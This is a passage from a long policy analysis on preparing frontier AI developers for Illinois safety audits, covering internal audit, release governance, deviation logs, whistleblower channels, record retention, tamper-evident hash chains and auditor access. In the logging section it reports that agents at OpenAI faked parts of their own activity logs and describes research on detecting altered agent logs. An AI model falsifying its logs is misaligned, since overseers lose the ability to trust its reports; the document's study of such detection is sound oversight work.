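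A developer can also change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018, then shared it with an outside firm, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. An AI developer that copies Monzo should not hire its internal audit firm for its Illinois audit, because the firm would be judging controls it had already approved.

#### False comfort

The most serious objection is that internal audit may reassure directors without finding the real problems. Gomez and colleagues describe the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it failed to patch known security flaws, which attackers exploited. Reviewers who read only the policies would have found little wrong.

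Managers can also influence internal auditors informally, even when the auditors are formally independent. Schuett therefore considers outside auditors a necessary complement. METR's work at Anthropic supports this view, since its review of a February 2026 report found the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no".

Internal audit is worth having if its staff test how controls work in practice. A developer that has the resources only for document reviews should tell its board that these reviews provide little evidence of whether the controls work.

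### Arrangements at four developers

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, OpenAI's two frameworks, Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 and xAI's of August 2025.

| Developer | Who reviews and decides | Oversight above management | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Experts draft the risk report; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the internal criticism | Any case in which the officer withheld approval |
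| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards; company leaders accept or reject them | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Every rejected recommendation, with the reason |
| Google DeepMind | One or more of several councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | The AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company applies the framework | Which council had to approve each release |
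| xAI | "Risk owners" are responsible for particular dangers | Little published detail | Who could stop a release, and what the board saw |

Anthropic has published the most about its responsible officer. GovAI notes that Anthropic promised this post in the first version of its policy. According to Anthropic, the officer approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Because the chief executive and the officer must both approve a risk report, either can presumably block it.

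The officer also interprets the policy and receives complaints about violations. The three-lines model would separate these jobs, since someone who has approved a release is badly placed to investigate whether it broke the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He has the standing to stop a release because he is a co-founder, but leading the company's science also gives him a stake in the models he judges.

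Anthropic partly compensates for this by giving unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the policy ultimately rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. He counts the veto points for senior officers, the board and the Trust among the commitments that matter most. An Illinois auditor would also need to check whether the officer has the same powers under the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic (2026) lists alongside the policy.

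At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, so only company leaders, and possibly the board committee, can stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. Minutes from the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in would be good evidence of whether the committee can use that power.

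OpenAI has also reorganized the staff who supply the evidence. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company moved its Preparedness team into other groups in August. The team had tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. The move may bring testers closer to the engineers, but it could also leave them reporting to managers who want to release the model. An auditor would compare the testers' reporting lines, headcount and budgets before and after the change.

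Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left some doubt about which council must approve a response plan. It listed the AGI Safety Council and two other bodies as examples of those that could. If a plan went to only one of them, an auditor could not tell from the framework whether it was the right one. Google DeepMind could fix this with a one-page list that matches each kind of decision to one council.

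xAI's risk owners are a sensible start, because each danger has someone responsible for it. After the apparent breach with Grok Code Fast 1, an auditor would want to know whether any risk owner had objected and whether anyone had to listen.

### The deviation log

A deviation log lists every time the company missed a step it had promised to take, whether or not it caused harm. It is separate from the incident register, which covers events such as a model escaping its limits.

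The table shows an entry for the hypothetical company that released a model on 1 June, two days before it finished the biological evaluation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Finish the biological evaluation before release |
| How staff found it | 5 June: a compliance analyst compared the month's release dates with test dates |
| Grade | 6 June: material; the head of risk decided, not the release team |
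| Reported to | The safety officer on 6 June; the board committee on 8 June |
| Cause | The release system exempted "previews" from the check |
| Correction | 15 June: engineers removed the exemption, then tried to release a dummy preview, and the system blocked it |
| Similar cases | The analyst checked every other preview that year and found no more late tests |
| Public statements | 9 June: staff corrected the system card, which had described all tests as complete before release |

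Staff should decide in advance how to grade lapses, based on what each missed step could have let through. They should also look for patterns in small lapses, because five late approvals in a month may mean that nobody has time to do them properly.

Lawyers may reasonably worry that the log records admissions of fault, since the Act does not reduce penalties for lapses the company finds itself. But the auditor has to report material deviations anyway, and a company that found and fixed a problem in two weeks can give her a much better explanation than one that learned of it from her.

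#### Anthropic's published lapses

Few developers have published lists of their own lapses. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, Anthropic disclosed four:

| Lapse | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests |
| It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy | It reworded the policy, which it called ambiguous |
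| Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as several attempts or step-by-step reasoning | It began tracking these gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish a required safety margin for larger models | It noted in the new policy that its methods could not give confident predictions |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That judgment is plausible for a three-day delay, but less obvious for weak elicitation, which can make a dangerous model look safe. An auditor would want to know who made the judgment and whether anyone had repeated the weak tests properly.

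In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. This can be right, for example when a deadline leads to worse tests, but it can also make a company look more compliant without making its models safer. The log should therefore record whether each correction changed the company's practice, its rules or both.

A log of deviations also may not show that a company relaxed a rule just before it would have applied. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude a wider group of insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to withstand. It applied that standard for the first time eight days later. Anthropic published the change and called it minor, and no deviation occurred. An auditor would learn of the change only by reading the policy's version history alongside the log.

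Anthropic has since strengthened its procedures. It now promises regular internal reviews, a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and quarterly updates to the board on reported breaches. It must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach involving a material safety risk. The outside review covers only procedure, and the Illinois audit will mostly do the same.

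The gap in the bioweapon filters is a much harder test of these procedures than a three-day delay. It lasted so long that the routine checks must either not have covered contractors' conversations or not have worked. An auditor would ask when someone first noticed the gap, how soon the board learned of it, and which other groups of users the company then checked.

### Anonymous reports from employees

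Some lapses are discovered only because an employee reports them. Davis Wright Tremaine counts internal reporting among the features that distinguish Illinois's Act from the California and New York laws. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

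The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done, so it needs a way to reply to people who report anonymously. A simple method is a web form that issues a case number and password, which the employee can use to read updates and answer questions. The system should record when each update is posted so that the company can prove it kept to the schedule. The Act does not specify when the updates end, so the company should post a dated message explaining why it is closing the case.

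At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The rule removes the duty to share a report with an accused officer or director but does not forbid it, although Morrison Foerster's summary says the rule excludes anyone implicated. A careful company would ban such sharing in its own rules and choose in advance who handles a complaint about the safety officer. It should also remove details that identify the reporter, because only three or four people may have known about a particular test.

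Anthropic has already had to fix a related weakness. Its earlier policy sent anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person most likely to be responsible for a breach. Staff can now choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the policy.

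Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports, because they are independent of management but can still keep sensitive information inside the company. Some employees may prefer to speak to an outsider. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which staff told reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior managers. The Illinois auditor should therefore interview some employees privately and check whether the problems they describe appear in the deviation log.

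The Illinois Act's large penalties do not apply to a company that fails to run the reporting channel or retaliates against an employee, so an employee would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. However, if the company promises the channel in its safety framework, breaking that promise becomes punishable.

The other gap looks like a drafting error. The Act exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under Section 30, while the reporting rules are in Section 20. Lawmakers should correct the reference before it leaves an employee unsure whether a report to the state will stay confidential.

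### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Developers may also offer the auditor a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. Before awarding one, a certification body reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. Preparation often takes six months to a year, or less if the company is already certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, because the two standards have a similar structure.

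Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, 13 months after the standard was published. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for particular AI services, but these certificates may not cover the teams that train their most advanced models. OpenAI says in its legal framework that its approach is "informed by" the standard, which does not mean it is certified. An auditor should check the scope stated on each certificate before relying on it.

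A certificate can save the auditor some work on internal controls. But the company largely sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. The certification body does not test whether a model can help build a weapon, and it checks only a sample of the company's work. Anthropic announced its certificate four months before the gap in its bioweapon filters began.

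## Storing records and giving auditors access

An auditor in 2029 may want to repeat a test that engineers ran in early 2028. She will need the exact model they tested and proof that nobody has edited the results since. If the developer waits for her request before deciding what to keep, it will probably have deleted something she needs.

### How long to keep records

The Illinois Act sets only two retention periods. The EU's Code of Practice sets more for the companies that sign it, most of them in its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The law firm Freshfields summarizes another from the transparency chapter.

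| Record | Minimum period | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit report, without redactions | As long as a frontier model is in deployment, plus five years | Illinois |
| Information the developer removed from a published document, such as a system card | Five years | Illinois |
| Information gathered about serious incidents | Five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later | EU Code |
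| Detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations, safeguards and place in larger AI systems | Ten years after the model goes on the market | EU Code |
| General documentation of a model, including its training process and data | Ten years after the model goes on the market | EU Code |
| Key decisions in assessing and reducing risk | No stated period | EU Code |

The Illinois Act leaves two retention periods unclear. Because an audit covers the whole company, "a frontier model" could mean any of the developer's models. If so, a developer that always has one in use could never discard a report. The Act also does not specify when the five-year period for redacted information begins.

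Suppose a company releases a model on 1 February 2028 and withdraws it three years later. It must keep the hidden passages of the system card until February 2033, counting from publication. Even on the narrower reading, it must keep the audit report until February 2036, and the EU documentation until February 2038. If staff apply each period separately, they could delete the passages that explain a test while still holding the audit report that relies on them. A safer rule is to keep everything about a model for ten years after release or five years after withdrawal, whichever is later.

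Neither text sets a retention period for most of the raw evidence. The EU Code requires a detailed description of each evaluation, but not the transcripts. Under the Illinois retention rules, a developer could delete every transcript the day after it published a system card, which would leave its auditor very little to test.

### What a repeat test needs

Repeating an evaluation requires a full record of what staff did, as well as the checkpoint, the questions and answers, the test software and every library it depends on, the simulated computer systems, and the safeguards at their original settings.

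Keeping checkpoints secure is harder than finding space for them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 20 checkpoints take up 40, which is little for a company that trains such models. But each stored checkpoint is another copy that could be stolen, and a version without safeguards is the most useful to a thief. Signatories to the EU Code commit to keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights of an unreleased model, encrypting those weights, and checking at least every six months who can access them. The same rules make sense for an archive of old checkpoints. The developer should store the encryption keys separately and give them to more than one person, since losing the only key would make the evidence unreadable.

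Test questions also need protection, because if they leak into the training data, the next model may memorize the answers. Engineers can put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in every test file so they can find and remove the file before training. Old test software is likely to have known security flaws, so staff should run it only on a network with no connection to anything else.

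Developers cannot archive some parts of a test. For example, if a developer used another company's model to grade answers, that company may change or withdraw the model. The developer can keep only the grader's instructions and outputs, which let an auditor check the calculation of a score but not rerun the grading.

### Showing that nobody altered a record

The simplest protection is an access log, which lists everyone who opened, copied, changed or deleted a file. It offers little protection if the people who manage the archive can also edit the log, so another team should control the log.

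A hash chain makes changes visible even if someone gets around the access log. A hash function H turns any record into a short value, and changing the record almost always changes the value. In a chain, each value depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the record at position i, h_i is its hash, and ‖ means writing one value directly after the other. In a toy version that can easily be worked out by hand, H is the remainder after dividing by 97, h_0 = 0, and each result is written as three digits. Each record is the number of tasks, out of 200, that the hypothetical model solved in the security test. In the last column, someone has changed the second record from 104 to 099, which lowers the release version's score from 52 percent to just below the 50 percent threshold.

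| Record | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: early checkpoint, 092 solved | 0092 mod 97 | 92 | 92 |
| 27 March: release version, 104 solved | 92104 mod 97 | 51 | 46 |
| 14 April: five attempts per task, 139 solved | 51139 mod 97 | 20 | 64 |

The change alters the second hash, which alters the third. Anyone who knows that the chain should end in 20 can tell that somebody has changed an earlier record.

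The toy function is far too weak for real use. A forger could replace 104 with 007 unnoticed because the remainder would stay the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible values, and nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same value. A developer may need its archive for more than ten years, so it should be able to add a newer function before an old one becomes unsafe.

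An administrator who controls the whole log can still change the second record and replace the two later hashes with 46 and 64, so that the chain looks intact. To prevent this, the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor or a trusted timestamp service. The service signs the hash with the date and time, without receiving the record itself. If the auditor received 20 on 14 April, a chain that ends in 64 shows that someone changed the log. An administrator can still alter, undetected, any records added since the company last sent a hash, so sending one every day is much better than sending one every quarter.

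A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the record is true. If an engineer typed 099 instead of 104 on 27 March, the chain would preserve the wrong number. It also cannot reveal a test that nobody entered.

### Research on records that outsiders can check

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hash chain proves about an AI agent's log. The harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, normally writes this log. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made it omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified as intact in all 28 runs.

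Logs can also lose content when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model reply it could not process and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, and careful readers found only some of the changes. Panels of human readers identified 37 percent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the originals. One AI reader identified 85 percent of the altered logs but also wrongly suspected 42 percent of the originals.

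Comparing the harness's log with a second one worked much better. The second log recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and the harness could not write to it. In one set of runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The runs were programming tasks limited to seven minutes, so the method may do worse on agents that run for days. The researchers also controlled the second log themselves. At a developer, one company would own both logs, so a separate security team should run the second one and send its hashes to the auditor. The model must not be able to reach the second log, because agents at OpenAI have faked parts of their own activity logs.

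Even an accurate and complete log can record an unreliable measurement. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers used language models on shared online services as observers. They hashed every request and response and made each finished run impossible to edit. The records had no engineering defects, but the study failed its preset reliability threshold in both planned campaigns. An auditor therefore has to check whether a test gives stable results, even when the company has preserved those results well.

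*AuditWeave* (2026) addresses the more routine problem of tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. It records source documents, data processing steps and model outputs in a single hash-chained ledger. An auditor could use such a ledger to trace the 46 percent in a system card back to the 200 attempts behind it.

#### Tests inside sealed hardware

Sometimes a developer will not release its model's weights, and the auditor will not reveal her test questions in case the developer trains on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which both sides load encrypted files into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The test runs there, and the hardware then signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, so that anyone can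 later check which model got which score.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype worked, but on a small model and at a high price. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about 110 times as long. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. They think newer processors could cut the extra cost to about five times the normal price. However, the largest models need several graphics processors working together, and the secure hardware of 2025 could not combine them.

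Sealed tests release only the overall result, so an auditor cannot read the transcripts to find refusals and broken tools. The developer and the auditor must also both trust the company that made the hardware. For now, sealed tests are better suited to confirming a particular score than to replacing an auditor's own examination.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a similar design to AI models that assess grant applications. An outsider could verify that the approved model, scoring rubric and instructions were used, and that nobody changed the assessment afterward. A developer could use the same approach to prove which AI grader marked its tests.

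### What the auditor may see

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published with redactions. The developer may require her to review material on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing material. It may impose these limits only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

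The developer does not need the same rules for everything. A sensible contract might look like this:

| Material | How the auditor works with it | What she may take away |
|---|---|---|
| Full versions of published documents; committee minutes | Secure online data room | Notes and agreed copies |
| Test transcripts; incident files | The developer's office, on its computers | Notes, after a security check, and hashes of the files |
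| Methods of defeating safeguards; dangerous biological answers | A locked room, open only to named specialists | Conclusions without working details |
| Model weights | Tests through a restricted interface | Test results and the hash of the weights |

The auditor does not need a copy of the weights to confirm that customers are using the tested version. Engineers can hash the weights of both versions while she watches, and matching hashes show that the weights are the same. Limiting how much output the interface can send makes it harder for anyone to extract the weights through it.

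Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, or giving auditors an AI-written summary. A summary is a weak substitute because auditors cannot tell what the AI left out. They should at least choose a few of the original documents themselves, read them on site and compare them with their summaries.

The EU Code's terms for outside evaluators are a useful template for the testing part of an audit. Under the Code, evaluators should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Signatories may not store or analyze evaluators' test questions and results without the evaluators' permission. Auditors need the same protection, because a developer that watches their tests could fix only the problems they are about to find.

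#### AI tools in the hands of auditors

A confidentiality agreement also has to cover the auditor's software. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a ruling of 2 December 2026 in the trademark case *Airbnb v. Tillman*. Alan Tillman, who represented himself, had let OpenAI's Codex program read a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge ruled that giving the program access still counted as submitting the files to it, and that Tillman had broken a court order by not first certifying the required safeguards in writing.

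The ruling interprets one court order and does not bind auditors. But an audit firm could easily make the same mistake, and the AI tool it uses may come from a competitor of the company it is auditing. The contract should specify which tools the auditor may use, where they run and when they delete the material they process.

#### When limits defeat an audit

Restrictions that each look reasonable can together make an audit impossible. Suppose an auditor has to read 40 incident files, which take three hours each. If the reading room is open ten hours a week, these files alone will take her 12 weeks. If she also isn't allowed to take notes, she will have to write her report from memory.

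Accountants expect an auditor to document the evidence behind her conclusions, which conflicts with a ban on her keeping material. To satisfy both, the developer could store her working papers in a locked archive at its office and let her take away only their hashes. A hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but if a dispute arises later, she can use the hashes to prove whether the archived papers are still the ones she wrote.

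The Act does not specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary". The contract could require the developer to answer each request within, say, two working days, and to explain any refusal in writing and offer an alternative. The auditor should list any remaining refusals in her report, which must describe the nature of the information she reviewed. Latham & Watkins advise developers to put security rules into their auditors' contracts well in advance. Developers could adapt the rules they already use for red teams and for outside access to model weights.

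### Redacting the audit report

The developer, not the auditor, prepares the redacted copy of the audit report and has an interest in hiding bad findings. The Act allows only redactions that are "necessary" for purposes such as protecting trade secrets or public safety.

The developer sends Illinois officials the same redacted report that the public gets, and if they ask to see the report itself, the Act again permits redactions. The Attorney General might obtain the full text through an investigation or a lawsuit, but the Act doesn't give it to him automatically. In the EU, signatories to the Code must give the AI Office unredacted reports on their models unless national security law requires redactions. They need to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce risk, so European officials see more than the public does. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports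 to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

Good redaction removes the dangerous detail and leaves the finding. From "Testers defeated the biological filter in 3 of 40 attempts [method removed for public safety]", readers can learn what went wrong but not how to repeat it. The auditor can make redaction easier by putting sensitive details in an annex from the start. Before publication, she should also check that the redacted copy still agrees with the full one, and object in writing if the company has hidden a conclusion.

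### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the facts in them. If an engineer emails a lawyer to ask whether an injury is reportable, the email may be privileged, but the injury and the machine's log are not. A separate American rule protects "work product", meaning material that a company or its lawyers prepare for litigation.

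| Record | Likely position in American courts |
|---|---|
| Test transcripts, access logs and incident logs from ordinary work | Not privileged, even if the company sends copies to a lawyer |
| A lawyer's memo on whether to report an incident | Privileged |
| Minutes of a release meeting that a lawyer attended | Privileged only where they record legal advice |
| An expert's report that a law firm commissioned | Depends on why the company needed the report |

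Illinois courts apply attorney-client privilege more narrowly than federal courts do. Since 1982 they have limited it to a company's top managers and the advisers whose opinions those managers normally rely on. The Illinois Attorney General would probably sue in those courts, so an ordinary engineer's message to the company's lawyer could be unprotected.

A company usually waives attorney-client privilege when it voluntarily shows a lawyer's advice to an outsider, such as an independent auditor. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not waived this protection by giving work product to its auditor, because the auditor was not Dow's adversary in litigation.

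The Illinois Act contains no rule on privilege. A developer could argue that it gave the auditor a legal memo only because the Act forced it to, and so did not waive privilege. No court has considered this argument under the Act, and Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege in the audit. It is safer to withhold the memo and give the auditor the separate record of the facts. The developer should then give her a list of the withheld documents, with dates, authors and general subjects, so that she can judge whether the gaps affect her conclusion.

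#### The cost of sending everything through lawyers

A developer might have its lawyers commission every safety test and copy the lawyers on every email, so that it can avoid handing over the records in a lawsuit. This often fails even to protect the records. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report anyway, because the bank would have needed a very similar report even without a lawsuit.

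Meta has recently had similar trouble in lawsuits over social media. Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns* reports that a California judge criticized how one of Meta's lawyers understood the standard for privilege. A federal judge later ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", shorthand for privileged documents.

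The tactic does more harm when it succeeds. If a test report is privileged, the auditor cannot use it to confirm that the company kept its promise. Engineers on other teams may never see it and may repeat the mistake. The company may also be unable to use the report in its defense. To rely on the Illinois good-faith exemption, for example, it has to show what it knew when it made the statement. Courts generally do not let a company rely on the helpful part of a privileged file while withholding other privileged material on the same subject.

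### Who else may ask for the records

Regulators may want this archive as well as auditors. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

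Marketing material and incident files are important in combination because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. Its lawyers can compare an advertisement that calls a model safe with what staff wrote about the same model that week. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies also received demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

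Outside evaluators may have to hand over records too. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's investigation also covers METR and that the FTC planned to send demands to other AI organizations. An Illinois auditor could face a similar demand. The state exempts her working papers from public records requests if they reach the state agency or the Attorney General, but that exemption does not block a federal subpoena or a court order. Her contract should require her, where the law allows, to tell the developer about any such demand before she hands anything over.

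Private plaintiffs and state officials can obtain records through lawsuits too. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, alleging that the company had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation must stop deleting relevant records, even those whose retention period has run out. Its archive therefore needs a way to immediately suspend automatic deletion of chat messages and test transcripts as well as formal reports. The access log should show when staff suspended deletion, because a court may penalize the company for relevant records lost afterward.

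## How long preparation takes

A developer can buy storage, software and legal advice in the last month before an audit, but it has to build a record of its practices over time. If nobody reviewed access to the model weights in March, a review in December will not prove that the company controlled access in March. Cooley warns that governance structures ready for an audit can take a long time to design and launch, but does not say how long. The first rounds of audits under three earlier laws suggest a figure.

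### Why controls need months of use

An auditor can often judge a control's design in a few days, but she can judge its operation only after it has run often enough to have had a chance to fail. If a control fails one time in ten, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − 0.9^n.

| Control | Runs in two months | Chance of a failure | Runs in six months | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
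| Summary of internal-use risk, every three months | 1 at most | 10% | 2 | 19% |
| Approval of a release, six a year | 1 | 10% | 3 | 27% |
| Monthly review of access to weights | 2 | 19% | 6 | 47% |
| Weekly review of monitoring alerts | 9 | 61% | 26 | 94% |

Six months is long enough to expose weaknesses in a weekly control, but not in a release process, because releases are too infrequent. To test how it handles rare events, the company has to run drills, such as a dummy release or a staged incident at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

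Accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report, which technology companies commission to show customers how they protect data. A type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a type 2 report covers how they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. A developer that starts preparing late could have something like a type 1 report by January 2028, but not a type 2 report.

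Missed evaluations are even harder to make up than missed monthly checks, because staff can start the checks next month but cannot recover a deleted checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor needs records from halfway through training to find out what a company knew then.

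### Three earlier audit laws

The table compares the lead time in Illinois with the time that companies had under the three earlier laws.

| Law | Starting point | First checked duties | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Signed July 2002 | Financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004 | 27 months |
| EU Digital Services Act | First platforms designated April 2023 | Duties from late August 2023; first audits finished a year later | 4 months to the duties, 16 to the audit |
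| New York City Local Law 144 | Enacted December 2021 | Enforcement from 5 July 2023 | 19 months |
| Illinois Act | Signed July 2026 | Framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 18 months |

#### Financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and requires the outside auditor of larger companies to give a separate opinion on those controls.

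Even companies with decades of audited accounts needed more time than regulators had planned. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first required larger companies to report on their internal financial controls for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2004, then moved the date to 15 November. Shortly before the first reports, it gave the smaller companies in that group up to 45 more days to file. It repeatedly postponed the auditor's opinion for the smallest public companies until 2010, when Congress permanently exempted those companies.

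The work also cost more than companies expected. In early 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion. These companies had spent an average of $4.36 million on the first year, 39 percent more than members had forecast the previous summer. The SEC had estimated that the managers' part of the work would cost $91,000 per company. That figure is not directly comparable, because it left out auditors' fees and was averaged over much smaller companies, but the SEC had clearly underestimated the work. Costs then fell to an average of $2.9 million in the association's survey for 2006.

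About one in six larger companies reported a material weakness in the first year, and about one in ten did in the second. A frontier developer should expect a worse first result because its controls are newer and its auditor has less practice.

#### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison, because auditors must judge how companies manage risks to the public. In April 2023 the European Commission designated 19 very large platforms and search engines. Their duties began four months later, their first audits were due within a year of that, and most of the reports came out in late November 2024, 19 months after designation.

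The Commission adopted the detailed rules for auditors in October 2023 and published them in final form in February 2024, five months into the first audit period. Platforms therefore had to begin keeping evidence before they knew exactly what an auditor would need.

Auditors rated compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative, so several platforms failed despite meeting most of their duties. Auditors gave no conclusion in some areas that the Commission was already investigating.

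Accounting firms had complained during the drafting that the law gave them few precise criteria. It uses words such as "timely", "diligent" and "proportionate", and auditors often had to rely on the platform's own definitions. Some also struggled to get data on how systems had worked earlier in the year, because platforms constantly change their algorithms. Illinois auditors will face both problems, because no Illinois body has to write detailed audit rules.

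#### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city postponed enforcement twice, from January to April 2023 and then to July, while officials finished the rules.

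For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools play a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply, so an employer that published nothing may have decided that its tool isn't covered or may have ignored the law.

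The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. Its auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received two complaints in about two years, and the city's 311 information line misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law.

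Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. Only a handful of companies will qualify as large frontier developers, and computing and revenue are easier to measure than a tool's influence on a hiring manager. The state will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so anyone will be able to see if a company on the list has published no audit report by 2029. But the Attorney General will still have to act on what the reports contain.

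### Do audits produce paperwork or safety?

Critics of audit laws argue that companies learn to produce the documents an auditor wants without changing their conduct. The New York law is good evidence for this because it sets no passing score. An employer could obey it fully, publish an audit showing a large gap between groups, and keep using the tool.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act supports a milder version of the objection. In July 2024 the Commission told the social network X that, in its preliminary view, the company had broken rules on advertising records, access for researchers and misleading account badges. The Commission reached this view through its own investigation, four months before the first audit reports came out, and fined X €120 million in December 2025. The pressure on X to change came from a regulator that could impose large fines, and the audit contributed little.

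The best evidence on the other side comes from Section 404. In a 2011 paper in *The Accounting Review*, Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham studied weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed and found that outside auditors had detected about three quarters of them, mostly by testing controls. Managers also tended to rate the weaknesses as less severe than the auditors did. The companies had already assessed their own controls, so the auditors' tests were finding faults that those assessments had missed.

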